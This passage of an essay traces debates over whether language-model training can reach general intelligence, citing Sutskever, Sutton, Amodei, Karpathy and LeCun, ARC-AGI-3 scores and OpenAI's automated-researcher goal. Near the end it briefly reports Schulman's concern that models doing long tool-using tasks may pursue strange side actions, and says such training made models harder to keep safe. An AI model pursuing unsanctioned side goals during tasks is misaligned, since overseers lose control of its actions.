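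OpenAI's leaders did not necessarily think the 2022 recipe was a finished design for AGI. In March 2023, Patel asked Sutskever whether generative models were the way to reach AGI. Sutskever said they would go very far, but he thought AGI would probably take a somewhat different form. He expected the next approach to combine several older ideas, but wouldn't say which.

### Making a text predictor usable

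Schulman's history of ChatGPT is the best evidence for the third account. He told Patel that some of his colleagues had been working on base models with the aim of "making them easier to prompt".

His own work on chat grew out of WebGPT, a system that answered questions using a web browser. People who get an answer often want to ask a follow-up, so the next version had to hold a conversation. The team soon noticed that it was good at helping with code. Then GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and people "forgot about chat for a little while". OpenAI's main reinforcement learning effort was still on the instruction-following models, because its customers used those.

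Chat prevailed partly because it was easier to define. Labellers for the earlier models in effect had to complete a text in a nice or helpful way, which Schulman thought confused both them and the model. Most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave, so labellers for chat gave more consistent data, and the model developed a more coherent personality.

General intelligence is not part of this history. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, the lecture that introduces Lambert's textbook, *RLHF Book*, still teaches the recipe this way in 2026. Pre-training produces "a glorified autocomplete model", and post-training makes it answer like a chatbot.

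People were already talking about AGI before ChatGPT, in the Charter, the August 2022 statement and Sutskever's October interview, so the claim that such talk came later is wrong. Working on a product also didn't stop people from thinking about AGI. Earlier in his own interview, Schulman had discussed what OpenAI should do if AGI arrived within two or three years, and said the companies would probably have to agree on limits to training and deployment. Amodei told Fridman it was untrue that his group left OpenAI because they disliked commercialisation, and said he had helped to build and sell GPT-3.

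The product account best explains details such as why OpenAI trained on customers' prompts and chose dialogue, but it doesn't explain why Leike's team was planning to train AI to do alignment research, which no customer had asked for.

### How far prediction can go

Whether the recipe can produce general intelligence is a separate question from whether its designers meant it to. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever gave the best-known argument that it can. Patel had suggested that a model trained to predict what people write could match people but not surpass them.

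Sutskever replied that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". The people who write text have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor has to work out what those are. You could then ask it what a person with far greater insight than anyone alive would do. No such person has written anything, but a model that understood how people's characteristics affect what they do might extrapolate from the people who have. He thought this would work "to a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

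Amodei illustrated the first step to Patel with a story in which Mary puts something in a room and Chuck takes it away while she isn't looking. To predict the words after "Mary thinks", a model has to keep track of what Mary knows as well as where the object is. Psychologists use stories like this to test young children.

The mathematics of the loss supports this step. Let p be the true probabilities of the next token and q the model's. Then

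average loss = H + KL(p ‖ q)

H is the part of the text that nobody could predict. As long as the model is missing anything that affects what people write next, the KL divergence stays above zero, and the model could still lower its loss by learning it.

However, the loss doesn't reward all improvements equally. Amodei said that if scaling ever hit a wall, his explanation would be that the tokens that matter most are too rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 determines whether a program works. Raising its probability from 1% to 50% lowers the average loss by about 0.0004. Raising the probability of a word that makes up a twentieth of the text from 50% to 51% lowers it by about 0.001, more than twice as much, even though only the rare token makes the program work. Amodei didn't expect this to stop progress.

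The extrapolation is the weaker step, because pre-training checks every prediction against something a person wrote, and nobody has written the words of Sutskever's imaginary genius. A model might correctly produce what the genius would say, or it might produce what ordinary people expect a genius to say, and the loss doesn't show which.

### Learning from people or from the world

Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning and received the 2024 Turing Award for it, doesn't think language models have a model of the world. In Patel's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), he said that they "have the ability to predict what a person would say" but can't predict what will happen. He argued that people do have a model of the world, and that a system that copies what they say is only mimicking them.

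Sutton's main objection is that a language model has no goal. He likes the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was a goal, Sutton disagreed because predicting tokens doesn't influence them. He also argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so a model has nothing to check its knowledge against.

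Sutton also objects that the model doesn't learn from what happens to it. Its weights don't change when a user replies unexpectedly, whereas an animal would adjust. He thinks we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence if we understood a squirrel, which learns about its world by trial and error without anyone showing it examples of the right behaviour.

Patel replied that models do adapt within a conversation, since they abandon a bad approach to a mathematics problem and start again. He added that the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of finding a correct answer. Sutton accepted that a system can have a goal in mathematics, but said that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by acting.

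In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation is "just short horizon RL" in which each episode lasts one token. The comparison is partly right. If a model earned a reward of 1 for drawing the token that really came next, and 0 otherwise, its expected reward would be the probability it gave that token, and raising this probability also lowers the pre-training loss. But Sutton cares most about learning from the consequences of actions, and in pre-training a guess has no consequences to learn from, because the text continues in the same way whatever the model guesses.

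Patel's better argument was that imitation can prepare a model to learn from the world. He compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. Sutton had said in the interview that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge, but that in practice those who do become attached to it and lose out to methods that learn from experience and computation alone. That was the theme of his 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, which others often cite in favour of scaling up language models.

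Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, described an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents that act over long periods and learn from the results. They also object to rewards based on human ratings, because raters usually judge a response before anyone has acted on it. For a cake recipe, they would prefer a reward based on whether the person who baked the cake found it tasty. One of their own examples, AlphaProof, started from human knowledge and moved beyond it, much as Patel proposed. It began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

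In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his former student, had founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. They argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. Training a network on new material tends to erase what it learned before. Oak Lab's success depends on solving this problem, which Sutton called "totally curable".

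### Doubts about how well models learn

Sutskever has a different objection, about how well models apply what they have learned. By November 2025 he had left OpenAI and was running Safe Superintelligence. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, he said current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

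Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, and suspects that companies choose their reinforcement learning tasks with published tests in mind.

Sutskever also thought that the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" had misled the field. People began to speak of general intelligence in reaction to programs that could only play chess, and pre-training seemed to fit the idea because more of it made a model better at nearly everything. He argued that a person isn't an AGI in that sense, since people lack a huge amount of knowledge and make up for it by learning throughout their lives. He now imagines a superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old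 who could learn any job.

Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, goes further and calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as quoted in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). Sutskever credits him with the observation that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain much of this, since it gave people excellent vision. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution can't have prepared them for those, so Sutskever suspects that people have a better method of learning.

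Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a more moderate case in another of Patel's interviews, *AGI is still a decade away*, recorded before GPT-6 Astra. He thought that agents built on language models would eventually work but still lacked several abilities, including continual learning. He also criticised reinforcement learning because, when a model reaches the right answer after several wrong turns, training makes those wrong turns more likely too. DeepSeek's GRPO has this weakness because it gives every token in a response the same score.

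Amodei answered these objections speaking to Patel in 2026. He agreed that models need far more data than people, and called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. A person's brain comes with structure from evolution, whereas a network starts from random numbers, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and human learning. He also expects models to generalise better as reinforcement learning tasks become more varied, as they did when pre-training text became more varied. Laboratories started with mathematics contests, then added code, and are now adding many other tasks. He said Anthropic wants models to generalise from these tasks, so it doesn't try to cover every skill.

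### The claim that it has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, that current language models are already generally intelligent. By this they mean that the models have enough breadth and depth of ability across many fields, judged by the standard we apply to individual people. That standard doesn't require perfection or expertise in everything, since no person has either. It also doesn't require learning the way people do or having goals of one's own, so a system that only answers questions can qualify.

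The case is strong under this definition. Sutskever had told Patel something similar in 2023, when he called AGI an ambiguous term and said an average college undergraduate qualifies as one. But the definition excludes by design what Sutton considers essential, so better test scores can't settle their disagreement. The Charter's definition instead requires outperforming people at most economically valuable work.

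ARC-AGI-3 is a more useful test of the sceptics' claims because it measures how well a system copes with something new. Its tasks are unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions, so the system has to explore and work out the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%.

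In September the foundation published two results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. Sceptics can no longer use this test as proof that language models can't learn by acting, though they could have six months earlier. But Astra's weights didn't change as it played, and the gap between its two scores suggests that it depended heavily on outside help to keep track of what it had found out.

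The foundation said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra qualifies, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). He has argued for decades that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training data. A high score on one unfamiliar test weakens that argument, though it can't show how reliable a model is elsewhere.

### What large-scale reinforcement learning changes

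Many of these objections were to imitation. Imitation made up most of the recipe in 2022, but developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

| Objection | The recipe of 2022 | With large-scale reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no goal | True of pre-training, but RLHF rewards people's approval | Much weaker, because the model earns rewards for completing tasks |
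| It can only imitate people | Applies to pre-training and demonstrations | Weaker wherever a program can recognise a better solution |
| It never sees the results of its actions | Applies | Weaker for software, but still applies to most of the physical world |
| It stops learning after training | Applies | Still applies |
| It needs far more practice than people do | Applies | Still applies, and the practice is expensive |

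Sutton's claim about goals was too strong even for the original recipe. Schulman told Patel that models have goals "in some meaningful way", since RLHF trains them to produce what people will like and judge correct. He found this reassuring in 2024, because a model whose only goal is approval for its next message has no reason to pursue anything else. But he added that a model doing long tasks with tools might have an incentive to do strange things along the way. The training that answers Sutton's objection also makes models harder to keep safe, as OpenAI found in 2026.

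Amodei told Patel he was 90% confident of having a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He still has doubts about work that no program can check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He already sees models generalise from checkable tasks to others, but thinks they might not do so fully.

Research is partly this kind of work, and OpenAI now wants its models to do research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and said it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In 2022 Leike,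 Schulman and Wu wanted AI to do alignment research so that people could keep more powerful systems safe. The 2028 target covers AI research in general, including work that makes those systems more powerful.
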